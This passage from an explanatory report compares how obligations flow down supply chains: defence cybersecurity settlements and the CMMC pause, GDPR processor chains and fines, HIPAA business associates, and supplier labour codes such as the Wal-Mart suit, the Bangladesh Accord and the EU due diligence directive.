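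| Aero Turbine and Gallant Capital Partners | July 2025 | $1.75 million | Air Force contract | The companies' own disclosure |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | Defence research | Whistleblowers |
| Swiss Automation | December 2025 | $421,234 | Orders from defence contractors | Whistleblower |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | Two Navy contracts | Government assessment |
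| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2,042,518 | Defence contract | Whistleblower |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | Army, Missile Defense Agency and NASA contracts | Whistleblower |

Whistleblowers started six of the eight cases, and none began because a prime contractor reported its supplier. Prime contractors may well deal with bad suppliers privately, by insisting on repairs or taking their orders elsewhere. If they do, the government and the supplier's other customers may never hear of it.

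MORSECORP's email host fell short of the federal standard for cloud services. The company had given itself a score of 104 for cybersecurity, but an outside consultant later put the score at -142, according to the law firm Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*. SecurityWeek reports that the whistleblower's lawyers said their client had raised concerns in January 2023 and that the company had no consolidated plan describing how it secured its systems.

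The government said that Georgia Tech's research arm had based the university's score of 98 on a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment that did not match any system it used for its defence contracts. An assessor who read only the paperwork might have found nothing wrong.

The Honeywell case concerned one network in one business unit between April 2020 and December 2023. Rachel Tenney, a former employee, sued in 2022 and received about $375,823 when the company settled in September 2026. Shumaker notes that the government did not allege a data breach. Under the Act, a company can be liable for billing while knowingly failing to meet the standard, even if no breach occurs.

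ILC's settlement two months later was the largest of the eight, and the whistleblower's lawyers called it a record (Whistleblower Law Collaborative, *ILC Dover Agrees to Pay Record High $13 Million*, 2026). The allegations covered contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA (Smoak, *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*, 2026). ILC's parent company said it had resolved the problems before it settled, and the agreement contained no admission of liability (Starks, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, 2026).

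Two of the settlements also included companies that had bought a contractor or part of one. Nightwing had taken over one of Raytheon's cybersecurity businesses and joined the settlement as its successor. A former Raytheon director of engineering received about $1.5 million for bringing that case, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. In the other settlement, the private equity firm Gallant Capital Partners settled alongside Aero Turbine, which it owned. Both companies reported the problem themselves, cooperated and fixed it promptly, and reportedly paid about 1.5 times the government's loss instead of the more usual double.

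### How common is poor security?

Settlements can't be used to measure how well subcontractors comply overall, because the companies involved aren't a random sample. A case depends on someone who knows about the failure being willing to report it, and on a government lawyer thinking it worth pursuing. The sum depends on how much the government paid under the contract and how the company behaved afterwards, so a $13 million settlement doesn't necessarily mean worse security than a $421,234 one. Most companies also settle without admitting anything.

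In the 2025 financial year, the Justice Department recovered more than $52 million in nine cybersecurity settlements, by Shumaker's count. That was less than one percent of the $6.8 billion it recovered under the Act. Not every cybersecurity case concerned defence. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with LOGZONE Over Cybersecurity Deficiencies* (2026) lists a $9.8 million settlement with Illumina in July 2025 over its gene-sequencing products. With about 200,000 companies in the defence supply base, a handful of cases a year could mean either excellent compliance or very poor detection.

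The settlements show that self-assessment can fail badly. LOGZONE's score was wrong by 280 points and MORSECORP's by 246. Errors that large are hard to explain as disagreements about a few technical requirements.

There is even less evidence on whether prime contractors check their suppliers. The GAO's report examined help for small companies, training for officials, the accreditation body and the Department's planning, but not whether primes verify what their subcontractors tell them. The Inspector General's 2019 finding, now seven years old, was about whether companies had implemented the requirements. A flow-down system can therefore run for years without any published measure of how well it works at the second or third tier.

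### Was the suspension justified?

The case for it rests mainly on cost. Small businesses make up roughly three quarters of the defence supply base, and the Department argues, citing Small Business Administration reports, that CMMC was driving innovative companies out. According to the GAO, the Department had earlier estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The higher figure would have been about a sixth of the total LOGZONE received from its two Navy contracts. A machine shop that sells mainly to carmakers might sensibly give up defence work, leaving the manufacturer with one fewer supplier.

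Many companies agreed. The Department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and Davies said over half favoured a pause and some reform. The companies and groups that chose to reply may not represent the whole supply base, but the complaint was plainly widespread. Davies also argued that a certificate shows compliance on one day and that compliance is not the same as security.

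Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the Department, disagreed, arguing in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB defended the programme as market-based and industry-led, but accepted that it could cut duplicate paperwork and unnecessary cost. The assessment companies asked how the Department would now prove that its suppliers follow the rules. Both The Cyber AB and the assessors have an obvious interest in certification, but Davies conceded that the Department still had to resolve the assessors' question.

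The cost argument applies only to the assessments. Defence contractors have been required to do the security work itself since 2017, and the suspension did not change that. A small company can save more than the price of an assessment only by not doing the work. Outside assessment does add expense, but it is also the part that would show whether the company had done what it promised.

Davies's objection to one-day checks also applies to the self-assessments that remain. A self-assessment is a snapshot too, and the company completing it wants the contract. The Department also seems unsure of their value. In July, while making self-assessments the main check on its suppliers, it asked industry whether they improve security in practice, one of seven questions listed by Holland & Knight (2026).

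On the evidence so far, the Department had good reason to doubt that it could certify every company on schedule at a price small firms could afford. It had much less reason to fall back on self-assessment without saying how many companies it would inspect itself. Each year it could send government assessors to a random sample of suppliers, including second- and third-tier ones, and publish how far their findings differed from the suppliers' own scores. This would cost far less than certifying every company. A machine shop would have some reason to expect a visit, and the Department would get its first sound estimate of how many of its suppliers protect the drawings.

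## How does data-protection law bind processors and sub-processors?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a chain of contracts that binds processors and sub-processors, much like the one that protects military drawings. It also puts some duties directly on every firm in the chain, so a regulator can fine a firm that has no contract with the customer at the top. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

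Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, a processor handles the data for the controller, and a sub-processor works for a processor. Suppose a hospital (the controller) hires a software firm (the processor) to run its patient records. The software firm stores the records with a cloud provider, which hires a support contractor whose engineers can log in to fix faults. The cloud provider and support contractor are both sub-processors. All four can reach the records, but the hospital has a contract only with the software firm.

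### Article 28, step by step

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a controller may use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" that they will protect the data properly. This duty applies before the contract is signed, and a good contract does not make up for failing to meet it. *Administrative Fine of EUR 4.5 Million Imposed on a Telecommunications Operator* (2025), a notice from Croatia's regulator, AZOP, reports that the operator was fined for several failings, including hiring a telemarketing firm without checking its security. The firm lacked even basic security measures.

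The contract must be in writing and describe the data, the purpose and the duration of the work. The software firm must promise to use the records only on the hospital's documented instructions, keep them secure, bind its staff to confidentiality and help the hospital answer patients' requests. It must delete or return the records when the work ends. It must give the hospital the information it needs to show compliance and allow audits and inspections.

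The promise to follow instructions bars the software firm from using patient records for its own projects. Mobius Solutions, which ran advertising campaigns for the music-streaming service Deezer, kept a copy of data on more than 46 million users after its contract ended. It had also used the data to improve its own product. *Data breach* (2025), published by the French regulator CNIL, describes this as use without instructions. The company argued that improving its service was part of performing the contract, and that three employees had copied the data without its knowledge. The CNIL rejected both arguments and fined Mobius €1 million, although the company had no establishment in the EU.

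The software firm also needs the hospital's written authorisation before it hires the cloud provider. The hospital can approve each sub-processor individually, or authorise them generally and receive notice of changes in time to object. Article 28 does not specify what happens after an objection. Large cloud providers' standard terms typically allow the customer to stop using the service, but this option is of little use to a hospital that keeps all its records there.

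Under the flow-down duty in Article 28(4) of the GDPR, the software firm must impose the same data-protection obligations on the cloud provider by contract, and the cloud provider must do likewise with the support contractor. The wording may differ as long as the substance is the same, whereas under the defence cybersecurity clause a contractor may change only the parties' names.

Article 28(4) also makes the first processor "fully liable" to the controller if a sub-processor fails to meet its obligations. If the support contractor leaks patient records, the hospital can claim against the software firm, even if the software firm chose its supplier carefully and copied every term. The software firm can then try to recover the money from the cloud provider. The software firm is responsible to the hospital for how its sub-processors actually perform, whereas the manufacturer in the defence example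 owed the Department only a properly drafted subcontract.

Some duties do not depend on the contracts. White & Case's *Chapter 11* explains that the EU's earlier Data Protection Directive generally imposed direct duties only on controllers, while the GDPR also exposes processors to enforcement and serious penalties. The cloud provider and the support contractor must therefore keep the records secure under Article 32 even if their contracts omit a security term. Taylor Wessing's *GDPR Processor Obligations* (2020) adds that processors must cooperate with regulators and that people can claim damages from processors. Such a claim can succeed only if the processor broke one of its own GDPR duties or went outside the controller's lawful instructions.

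Breach reports still go through the hospital, as the controller. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, and the controller then normally has 72 hours from becoming aware of it to notify the regulator. If the support contractor discovers a breach, its report may have to go through two other firms before the hospital can notify anyone. In the defence system, the subcontractor reports directly to the Department.

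### How far down must the hospital look?

Denmark's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, how much a controller must know about the lower tiers of its processing chain. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024).

The hospital should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, however low the risk. The software firm should supply these details without being asked and keep them up to date. The hospital needs them partly because patients may ask who has received their data, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that patients are generally entitled to the recipients' actual names. It also needs them to reach the right people quickly after a breach, or if a firm in the middle of the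 chain becomes insolvent or stops answering.

The hospital must also verify the guarantees of every processor and sub-processor in the chain. This duty applies whatever the risk, but higher risk calls for more checking. Patient records, for example, would justify more work than the hospital's newsletter mailing list. The hospital can use questionnaires, security policies, certificates, outside audit reports or its own inspections, and should repeat the check at suitable intervals.

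The hospital may rely on what the software firm reports about the cloud provider, but should ask for more if the answers look incomplete or wrong. The hospital still makes the final decision on using a sub-processor and is responsible for that decision. Mondaq's *Developments in data protection law* describes the Opinion as giving controllers greater responsibility for continuously ensuring adequate protection.

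According to the EDPB, a controller has no duty to ask systematically for copies of sub-processing contracts to confirm that the obligations have flowed down. It should decide case by case whether to request them, and should do so when a sub-processor suffers a breach or there are other reasons for doubt. Controllers should also have a process for checking a sample of the contracts.

### Does that leave the flow-down unchecked?

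It leaves many contracts unread. If the hospital has 40 software suppliers and each uses ten sub-processors, there are 400 contracts in the second tier alone. Reading 20 a year would take 20 years, and most of them would have changed by then.

The EDPB had reasonable grounds for accepting this. Article 28(4) and the contract with the hospital both already require the software firm to pass the obligations on. If it fails, the hospital can claim against it and the regulator can fine it. A hospital that collected hundreds of contracts might also spend money on lawyers that would be better spent checking whether the cloud provider encrypts its backups. The EDPB itself observes that contractual clauses alone can't show that the promised protections are in place.

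But the Opinion also accepts that a controller may be unable to judge a sub-processor's guarantees without reading the contract, which is somewhat inconsistent with imposing no duty to ask for it. The hospital can reasonably rely on the software firm's assurances for a low-risk service, but there is a strong case for reading at least the cloud provider's contract when patient records are involved. The EDPB's rule that checks should match the risk supports doing so.

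The support contractor's terms are harder still to check. Under the Opinion, the software firm must hand over its own contracts with sub-processors on request. The contract between the cloud provider and the support contractor is one step further down the chain, and the software firm may never have seen it. The hospital can ask for it to be passed up, but each firm has to cooperate. The GDPR therefore requires more of the customer at the top than the defence clause does, though most of the extra checking is likely to happen near the top of the chain.

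### Customers who can't negotiate

The software firm may not be able to get the terms it needs from the cloud provider. A large provider usually offers every customer the same data-processing agreement, and a small software company has little chance of changing it. The software firm then has to write its contract with the hospital around whatever the cloud provider will accept.

This weakens audit rights most. Article 28 expressly mentions inspections, but a provider with many thousands of customers won't want each of them inspecting its data centres, and some of its objections are sound, since every visitor is a security risk to the other customers. Providers commonly offer reports by outside auditors instead. These may be better than anything a hospital could produce itself, but the provider chooses the auditor and the scope, which may exclude the support contractor.

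The best evidence of weak bargaining power concerns the EU's own institutions. In 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees them, examined their licence agreement with Microsoft and found that they had too little control over which sub-processors Microsoft used and lacked meaningful audit rights. A smaller customer, such as a hospital's software supplier, probably can't negotiate adequate control or audit rights either.

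In a joint exercise in 2022, European regulators examined how dozens of public bodies used cloud services. The EDPB records that they identified eight challenges, including the difficulty of negotiating with dominant providers, poor control over sub-processors and problems with audits. The exercise covered only selected public bodies, so it can't show how common the problems are across the economy. There also appears to be no published estimate of how many sub-processing contracts contain the terms Article 28 requires, although regulators could produce one by sampling contracts at random.

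Large customers can sometimes get better terms when a regulator insists. In March 2024 the Supervisor found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke the data-protection rules for EU institutions. He closed the case in July 2025 after the Commission and Microsoft had changed their contract and some technical arrangements. A small customer can't count on a regulator to step in, and under the EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors, weak bargaining power does not excuse signing unlawful terms. A hospital that can't get such terms changed must find another supplier, do the work itself or take the legal risk.

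### Letting patients enforce the contract

In June 2021, the European Commission adopted two sets of standard contractual clauses that parties can use instead of drafting their own. One is for controllers and their processors, and the other is for sending personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Both let the controller ask for a copy of a sub-processing contract, although the processor may black out business secrets.

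The international set also gives rights to people who haven't signed the contract. Suppose the cloud provider is in India and the Portuguese software firm uses these clauses to send it the records. The patients are then third-party beneficiaries and can enforce many of the terms against either firm. For example, they can sue over poor security. They can also enforce the requirement that any further sub-processor accept the same obligations in substance, including the patients' rights as beneficiaries.

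The clauses exclude some terms from this arrangement. The commercial audit and sub-processing terms belong to the firms, so patients can't use them to demand an audit of the cloud provider or a copy of its contract with the support contractor. This limits the value of patients' rights, because a patient usually can't know that a contract three steps away lacks a security term. The rights are most useful after a breach becomes public.

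Third-party rights also work only where the law recognises them. Ireland generally keeps to privity of contract, so it made regulations in 2021 to ensure that people could enforce the international clauses there. The clauses for controllers and processors include no general third-party right of this kind, so patients whose data stay in Europe rely on the GDPR itself.

Both sets also cover the collapse of a firm in the middle of the chain. If the software firm becomes insolvent or disappears, its contract with the cloud provider must let the hospital end that contract and order the return or deletion of the records. Without such a term, the patients' records might be left with a cloud provider that had no contractual duty to the hospital and was no longer being paid to keep them.

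### The American health-privacy rules

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) at first relied much more heavily on contracts. It bound hospitals, insurers and other "covered entities", which had to obtain written promises from their contractors, known as business associates. The contractors had to obtain similar promises from their subcontractors. The federal government could penalise a covered entity, but generally not its contractors or subcontractors.

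Congress changed this in 2009, and the Department of Health and Human Services extended the change to subcontractors in a rule issued in January 2013. A subcontractor that creates, receives, stores or transmits patient information for a business associate is now a business associate too. It must follow HIPAA's security rule, and the Department can penalise it directly. If the hospital were in Ohio, the software firm, the cloud provider and the support contractor would all be business associates. The cloud provider would qualify even if it stored only encrypted records and had no key.

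The contracts are still required, but the law now binds subcontractors even without one. A firm becomes a business associate because of the work it does, even if no one has sent it the right agreement. By contrast, the machine shop in the defence example might have no obligations if its order lacked the clause.

HIPAA is also clearer than the GDPR about who deals with whom. The hospital must obtain assurances only from the software firm, which must obtain them from the cloud provider. Each firm is responsible for its contract with the subcontractor directly below it, and must take reasonable steps if it learns of a pattern of violations by that subcontractor. This is easier to administer than the European approach, in which the hospital remains responsible for verifying the whole chain. However, under HIPAA the hospital may know very little about the firms that hold its records.

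The Department enforces the contract rule against health providers' contractors. In 2023 MedEvolve, an Arkansas company that sold software to medical practices, paid $350,000 in a settlement after leaving information about 230,572 people on a server open to the internet. The alleged violations included failing to sign a business associate agreement with a subcontractor. The settlement also covered the exposure and a missing risk analysis, so we don't know how much MedEvolve would have paid for the missing agreement alone.

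Patients can't sue under HIPAA itself, though state attorneys general can bring cases on their behalf. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed that covered entities obtain written verification from their business associates, at least once a year, that the required technical safeguards were in place. Business associates would have to obtain the same verification from their subcontractors. In each case an expert would have to analyse the systems first. The defence clause requires no such verification.

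### British fines for poor security

In March 2025, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined a processor under the UK GDPR for the first time, according to Clifford Chance's *ICO fines processor after inadequate security measures lead to widespread disruption* (2025). The processor, Advanced Computer Software Group, supplied software to the National Health Service and other care providers. In August 2022, hackers entered its health and care subsidiary's systems through a customer account that needed only a password. They took information about 79,404 people, including instructions for entering the homes of 890 people receiving care there.

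The ICO's *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (2025) also lists weak vulnerability scanning and poor management of software updates. The ICO first proposed a fine of £6.09 million but reduced it to £3,076,320, partly because Advanced had worked with the authorities after the attack. Advanced agreed not to appeal.

The Capita case was much larger. Capita's pensions subsidiary handled data for more than 600 organisations providing pension schemes, and hackers stole data belonging to 325 of them in March 2023. They took records on about 6.6 million people across the group. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) reports fines of £6 million for the subsidiary and £8 million for the parent company. The ICO had first proposed a combined £45 million.

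An alarm sounded within ten minutes of the malicious file reaching a Capita employee's device. Capita aimed to respond within one hour but took 58 hours to isolate the device. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), the intruder was using an administrator's account less than five hours after the alarm. Capita's security team was understaffed, and the company had been warned at least three times about weaknesses that let an intruder move through its network. Repeating a security promise in hundreds of pension contracts would not have made Capita isolate the device any sooner.

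The parent, fined as a controller, paid a larger share of the fine than its pensions subsidiary, which was a processor. As a controller, the parent held data on only 213,887 of the people affected, while the subsidiary held data on about 5.7 million. But the parent also ran information security for the whole group, and the ICO found it ultimately responsible for the systems on which most of the subsidiaries stored personal data. A pension scheme that checked only the subsidiary would have missed the company that controlled much of the subsidiary's security.

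In both British cases, the ICO penalised processors for failing in their own legal duty to keep data secure, not for a missing flow-down term. The cases are good evidence that processors can be held directly liable, but they don't show whether the contracts were in order.

### Fines for missing contracts

The clearest continental decision on a missing sub-processor contract comes from Poland. McDonald's Polska had hired a public relations company, 24/7 Communication, which also ran a system for scheduling restaurant staff. A badly configured server exposed a copy of the database, with employees' names, working hours and national identity or passport numbers. The EDPB's *Polish SA* (2025), a summary of the Polish regulator's decision, records that 24/7 Communication had used another firm to process the data without a sub-processing agreement. The two firms signed one only after the breach,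 while the regulator was investigating.

The regulator fined 24/7 Communication €43,680, including €10,080 for the missing agreement. It fined McDonald's, the controller, €4,022,773, including €387,738 for breaking the duty to use only processors with sufficient guarantees. Fines depend on a company's size as well as its conduct, so the gap doesn't show how much more blame the regulator placed on McDonald's. But the regulator had good reason to scrutinize McDonald's. The parties had not carried out the audits and inspections provided for in the contract, and McDonald's never asked for administrative access to the scheduling system, though it could have. The law firm CMS lists the decision as partially final.

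Spain's regulator imposed a larger fine, of €120,000, on the parcel company FPL for a similar lapse. Bristows' *Your parcels with a neighbour* explains that FPL had only a verbal contract with its sub-processor, Bee Logistics, and no authorisation from the controller to use it. The regulator came across the lack of a written contract after a customer complained about a parcel.

In 2026 regulators also penalised gaps nearer the top of the chain. The courier company DPD Polska used outside carriers to move parcels between its branches and had no data-processing agreements with them. DPD argued that it had hired them to transport boxes, not to process data. But the carriers helped load and unload the parcels and could read the names and addresses on the labels. The Polish regulator UODO's *GDPR breach by a courier company* (2026) reports a fine of 6.251 million zlotys for the missing agreements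 and another 5.209 million for other failings.

The Greek regulator fined the country's family affairs ministry €200,000 and its processor, EETAA, €150,000 after a ransomware attack that put about 2.5 million people's data at risk. MLex's *Greek ministry, EETAA fined €350,000 after ransomware attack* (2026) reports that the regulator found outdated, poorly secured systems and no active contract that met the GDPR's requirements. Regulators can also fine parties at the bottom of the chain. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid-3203* (2026) lists a €2,415 Polish fine on a sub-agent in door-to-door sales who had introduced an unauthorised tool for sharing customers' data on private phones.

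Of these cases, DPD gives the most reason to hope that regulators will check the contracts themselves. The regulator opened the case on its own initiative after inspecting the company, and the published account mentions no leak. The other Polish, Spanish and Greek cases over missing contracts followed a breach or a complaint. A company that leaves out a required term may therefore go unnoticed for years if nothing goes wrong, but a regulator that does look can easily prove a contract is missing by asking for it.

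## What happens when a company passes its own code of conduct to suppliers?

When a company writes its own code of conduct into supplier contracts, the suppliers owe compliance to the company, and the people the code is meant to protect usually can't enforce it. Unlike the defence and data-protection clauses described so far, which a government backs, a voluntary code may have no enforcer except the company that wrote it. That company can decide how hard to look for violations and what to do about them.

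Labour codes are the best-studied example. Suppose a clothing brand adopts rules against child labour and locked fire exits, and puts them into its contract with a garment factory. The brand may send auditors to the factory, but the factory's workers have no contract with the brand.

### The workers who sued Wal-Mart

Wal-Mart wrote a code called "Standards for Suppliers" in 1992 and included it in its contracts with foreign suppliers. The suppliers had to follow local laws and industry standards on issues such as pay, hours, forced labour and child labour. In 2005, employees of suppliers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued Wal-Mart in California.

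The workers alleged that Wal-Mart knew its suppliers often broke the code. They said that only eight percent of its audits in 2004 were unannounced, that inspectors were under pressure to write good reports about bad factories, and that Wal-Mart's low prices and short deadlines forced suppliers to break the rules. The trial court dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2009. In its opinion, available on FindLaw as *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc*, the appeals court assumed that the workers' factual allegations were true but found that they had no legal claim.

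The workers relied mainly on a sentence saying that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection of production facilities". They argued that this was a promise to monitor the suppliers and that they could enforce it as third-party beneficiaries. The court decided that Wal-Mart had only reserved a right to inspect, and so had made the suppliers no promise that the workers could enforce. The sentence appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the same paragraph let Wal-Mart cancel a supplier's orders for breaking the code but set no penalty if Wal-Mart never inspected.

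The workers also relied on the suppliers' promise to Wal-Mart that they would treat workers properly. This claim failed because a beneficiary can sue only the party that made the promise, and the workers were suing Wal-Mart. The court did not decide whether the workers could have enforced the code against their employers.

Three other theories failed too. Wal-Mart was not the workers' joint employer, because setting prices, deadlines and quality standards is not day-to-day control over a factory's staff. It was not negligent, because it had no duty to protect the workers, and its voluntary inspections did not create one. It also did not have to hand over its profits, because its connection with the workers was too remote.

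The words "will undertake" sound like a commitment, and another court might have given them more weight, but the workers would still have had to show that Wal-Mart and its suppliers intended to give them a right against Wal-Mart. A buyer that wanted workers to have that right would have to promise to inspect and say who could enforce the promise.

Snyder, Maslow and Dadush explain in *Balancing Buyer and Supplier Responsibilities* that a buyer that takes steps to protect suppliers' workers may become liable to them if it does so carelessly. Buyers' lawyers therefore have reason to advise against such steps, and the law can discourage buyers from monitoring suppliers at all. Lawyers respond with disclaimers, under which the buyer may monitor its suppliers but accepts no duty to do so.

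### An agreement that brands signed with unions

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh avoided the difficulty workers faced in the Wal-Mart case because the brands made their promises to trade unions. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,138 people, according to Thomas, Hlavkova and El-Hosseny in *Bangladesh Accord arbitrations signal new beginnings*. The Accord followed in May. Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions, reports that about 200 brands and retailers from more than 20 countries signed it and that it covered over 1,600 suppliers.

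The brands committed to a programme of inspections, repairs and training. In 2016, two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, began arbitrations against two of the brands. Arbitration is a private hearing before a tribunal whose decision the parties agree to accept. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* describes the two issues as whether the brands had required their suppliers to make repairs by the Accord's deadlines, and whether they had negotiated commercial terms that let the suppliers afford the work. The unions could therefore challenge a brand over the prices it paid as well as the state of its suppliers' factories.

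Both cases settled, and the tribunal closed them on 17 July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) reports that the brands had paid more than $2.3 million towards factory repairs.

The settlements show that unions could use the Accord to get money for repairs, but they produced no ruling on how much a brand must do for its suppliers. The brands' names are also confidential, so other customers and investors couldn't respond. And the brands signed under intense public pressure after a disaster, which makes the Accord weak evidence that companies would accept such terms in ordinary times.

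### What auditors find and miss

Under most codes, no union can take the brand to arbitration, so the codes depend heavily on audits. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors had certified it. Some were trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows, which violated the standard the factory had passed. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites this case and examines what affects auditors' findings more generally.

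They used 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, carried out between 2004 and 2009 by one of the world's largest social auditing companies. They counted the violations in each audit, using only categories that auditors interpret the same way everywhere, such as child labour, working hours, minimum wages and safety. This criterion excluded workers' right to organise. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

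Short and colleagues compared different audits of the same factory, because a simple comparison between factories could be misleading if worse factories tend to get stricter auditors. They also adjusted for factors such as the year, the number of auditors and the number of previous audits.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8 percent fewer |
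| At least one auditor had audited the factory before | 4 percent fewer |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | 6 percent more |
| The team included men and women, instead of only men | 7 percent more |

Teams also recorded about one more violation when their best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses rather than two. Longer experience raised the count too, though by less with each extra year, while a graduate degree made no clear difference. Auditors found slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. This result only weakly supports the Wal-Mart workers' complaint about announced visits, although factory managers who know the date can still send child workers home.

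Who pays for an audit has a modest effect, about 0.6 of a violation per audit, but it is troubling because it appears in reports on the same factory. A conflict of interest is the obvious explanation, though the choice of who paid was not random, so some unmeasured difference between the audits could account for part of the gap. The researchers' interviews with the auditing company suggested that buyers nearly always decided who paid and did not base the choice on a supplier's record, which makes a conflict of interest more plausible.

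A larger limitation is that the study counts only the problems auditors reported. It can show that one kind of team reports more than another, but if every team misses the same locked exit, the exit won't appear in the data. The figures also come from a single company. They support having the buyer pay for audits, training auditors well and changing them regularly, but a brand can't use them to judge how far to trust a clean report.

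### Did the codes improve conditions?

Factories in the study did better on later audits. Compared with the first audit, the second found an average of 0.9 fewer violations, the third 2.2 fewer and the fourth 2.8 fewer. Factories may have fixed the problems, or their managers may have learned what auditors look for. The study also did not include factories without a code, which might have improved over the same years anyway.

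Locke, Qin and Brause studied audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries and concluded in 2007 that monitoring alone had achieved only limited results. Conditions seemed to improve considerably when Nike also helped suppliers schedule their work better and raise quality and efficiency. This suggests that some factories broke the code because they couldn't meet their orders any other way. But Nike did not choose which factories to help at random, and it may have worked most closely with those that were already improving.

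Later research on supplier audits reached similar conclusions. Suppliers were more likely to improve when the buyer monitored them cooperatively, when the auditors were highly trained, and when institutions in the factory's own country pressed it to comply. The last finding matters for any purely private code because a brand can't provide a working labour inspectorate itself.

### Who bears the cost of the code?

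The main objection to passing codes down a supply chain is that the strongest company writes rules that the weakest has to pay for. The brand can demand a new fire escape and a lower price in the same negotiation. If the factory then breaks the code to save money, the brand can cancel the order and blame the factory. Traditionally, buyers' lawyers have often tried to shift most of the responsibility away from the buyer, according to a commentary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *No Need to Reinvent Wheels* (2021).

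The American Bar Association's first set of model clauses on workers' rights was open to this objection, as its drafters now accept. Snyder and colleagues say they had imagined buyers trying to control irresponsible suppliers. The clauses required suppliers to guarantee that they met the buyer's standards, and a supplier was in breach if its guarantee proved untrue, however careful it had been. A factory might have to guarantee that no one at the mill worked under duress, although neither the factory nor the brand knew whether that was true.

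In 2020 the drafters consulted large Western buyers, suppliers in Asia, unions, auditors and others. They concluded that buyers often contribute to abuses through price pressure, tight deadlines and late changes to orders. If a brand doubles an order a week before shipping, for example, the factory may have to break the code's limit on working hours to fill it. The drafters concede that the consultations weren't rigorous enough to generalise from, although the Nike study gives their conclusion some support.

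The second version, published in 2021, makes three main changes:

- Both companies must carry out due diligence, which means looking for harm to workers and dealing with it. This replaces the supplier's guarantee that no harm exists.
- The buyer accepts a code of its own, called Schedule Q, on responsible purchasing. The supplier's code is Schedule P.
- Putting things right for the workers generally comes before cancelling the contract or claiming money. The buyer's right to reject goods made in breach of the code is also less certain if its own purchasing practices contributed to the breach.

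The supplier's duties still flow down to its subcontractors, and the factory can now answer a complaint about overtime by pointing to the brand's late order. This is fairer, but it may lead to disputes over who caused a violation, and a bad supplier could use the buyer's conduct as an excuse.

The model clauses are also optional, so a powerful brand can adopt the ones that bind its supplier and leave out the ones that bind itself. The drafters respond that codes won't protect workers unless buyers change too, and that the law increasingly requires buyers to act. The workers themselves gain less, because the second version keeps disclaimers against duties that the contract doesn't expressly state, partly to limit who can sue buyers. Workers in the position of those who sued Wal-Mart could still have trouble enforcing the code.

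### What EU law will require

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 backs some of these private codes with state enforcement. It requires very large companies to address harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations and their supply chains. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) narrowed it. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million, as well as foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover. Member states must apply the rules from 26 July 2029.

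The amendments kept the flow-down duty. Under the consolidated text published by the European Union (2026), a company must, where relevant, "seek contractual assurances" from its direct partners that they will comply with its code and obtain matching promises from their own partners. A covered brand would therefore ask the garment factory to accept the code and to get the mill to accept it too. If problems remain, the brand may also approach the mill directly.

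The duty to "seek" assurances is weaker than the GDPR's rule that a processor must impose its obligations on any sub-processor. If the factory refuses, the brand has not necessarily broken the law, but it must take other appropriate measures against the harm. Even with a signed clause, the brand must take steps to verify compliance.

Several rules address the complaint about cost. Terms for small and medium-sized firms must be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, and the brand must pay for any independent verification of their compliance. That should also reduce the conflict of interest that Short and colleagues found when suppliers pay. A small supplier can still ask to share the cost so that it can show the results to other customers. Where relevant, the brand must change its purchasing practices. If complying with the code would threaten a small supplier's survival, the brand may have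 to offer financial support, such as a cheap loan or a guarantee of future orders.

If all this fails, the brand must stop expanding the relationship and, where the law governing the contract allows, suspend it for the activities concerned. The brand does not have to suspend the relationship if doing so would clearly do more harm than the original problem, for example by putting a whole town out of work.

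National authorities will be able to investigate the brand and fine it up to three percent of its worldwide turnover. They can't use the directive to fine a small factory in Bangladesh, whose duties under the code come only from its contract. The 2026 amendments also removed the EU-wide rule on when victims can sue and a requirement on claims that unions and campaign groups bring for them, leaving both matters to national law. Where national law makes a company liable, using contract clauses or outside auditors won't automatically protect it.

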